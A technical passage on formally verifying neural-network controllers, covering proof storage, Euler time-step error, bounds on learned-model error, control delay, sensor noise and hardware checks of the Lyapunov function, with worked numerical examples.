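For the drone with lidar, the size of the record becomes a problem. The verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes, and storing 16 eight-byte limits for each would take about 350 gigabytes. If every cut halves a box, storing which dimension the verifier cut is enough, and this takes one byte per cut, or less than three gigabytes in total. It doesn't save time, because the checker has to compute the bounds again.

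Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers work only with particular underlying methods. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 list requiring such proofs from all entrants as a long-term goal. Until then, the most practical check is a second verifier that doesn't use the same library for its bounds. Neither a proof nor a second verifier would have caught the PVTOL error, because both check only the statement they are given, even if it covers the wrong states.

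### Time steps

A digital controller holds its output constant between updates while the machine keeps moving. The simplest discrete-time model, *Euler's method*, assumes that the velocity also stays constant during each step, so the next state is x⁺ = x + h·ẋ for a step of length h.

Take an unstable system ẋ = x + u with the controller u = −4.5x and an update every half second. The Euler model is

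x⁺ = x + 0.5(x − 4.5x) = −0.75x,

which converges. With V = x², V falls by 44 per cent at every step, and any verifier would prove the decrease condition. During a real step, however, u stays constant while x changes. Solving the equation exactly gives

x⁺ = e^0.5 x + (e^0.5 − 1)u ≈ 1.649x − 0.649 · 4.5x ≈ −1.27x.

The real state moves away from the target. Starting from 0.1, it goes to −0.127, 0.161, −0.205 and so on.

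A continuous-time proof would be just as misleading here. If the controller could adjust its output at every instant, the closed loop would be ẋ = −3.5x, which also converges. The Euler model can also wrongly predict divergence. With a step of 0.6 seconds, it becomes x⁺ = −1.1x, which diverges even though the continuous closed loop converges.

Short steps greatly reduce the error. With h = 0.05, the Euler model gives 0.825x and the exact solution 0.821x. But the error can be larger for other systems. When a frictionless half-metre pole is near upright with no torque applied, its distance from the target can grow by a factor of 1.248 in 0.05 seconds, while the Euler model gives 1.221. The difference is about 2 per cent in the state and 4 per cent in a quadratic V. A proof with κ = 0 shows that V never rises, but it does not guarantee a margin of that size.

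The designer can include the error in the proof. The gap between the Euler step and the true motion is at most h²/2 times the largest acceleration ẍ during the step. In the example with h = 0.05, this is at most 0.0046|x|, so the true next state is no larger than 0.83|x|, which proves convergence. With h = 0.5, the same calculation allows a next state of up to 1.47|x|, so the proof correctly fails.

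### Learned models, delays and sensors

The competition's Lyapunov benchmark, like the 2021 method, replaces the drone's equations with a network, so a proof carries over to the drone only with a limit on the network's error. Suppose that the network's prediction is never off by more than η, and that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the network meets the decrease condition, the real drone meets

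V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Lη

for as long as it stays in the region. V then eventually falls to about Lη/κ. With V = ‖x‖, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the drone settles within a distance of 0.1, and the region must be larger than that for the proof to mean anything. An average error on test data cannot replace η, because the inequality needs the largest error over the whole region.

Delay can destabilise a controller that has a valid proof. In the system x⁺ = x + u, the controller u = −1.2x gives x⁺ = −0.2x, which converges quickly. If the controller receives each measurement one step late, the motion becomes

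xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.2xₜ₋₁,

and the state oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 9.5 per cent per step. To include the delay in the proof, the designer can treat the previous measurement as an additional state variable.

Sensor error usually has a smaller effect. If the measurement in the same system is off by up to 0.01 but arrives on time, the next state is at most 0.2|x| + 0.012, so the state settles within 0.015 of the target. The verifier can treat the error as one more bounded disturbance, although a sensor with several readings adds several variables.

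### What to measure on the machine

A hardware test can expose errors in the model that no verifier can detect. Watching whether the pole stays up is a weak test of the proof, because a controller can succeed even when its V is wrong. Calculating V from the measured state at every update is more informative. If V rises inside the certified region by more than sensor error can explain, the model used in the proof does not describe the machine accurately.

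Ten minutes of operation at 20 updates per second gives 12,000 such comparisons. Most will come from states close to the target, where the machine spends most of its time, so the tests should start repeatedly from different states near the edge of the region.
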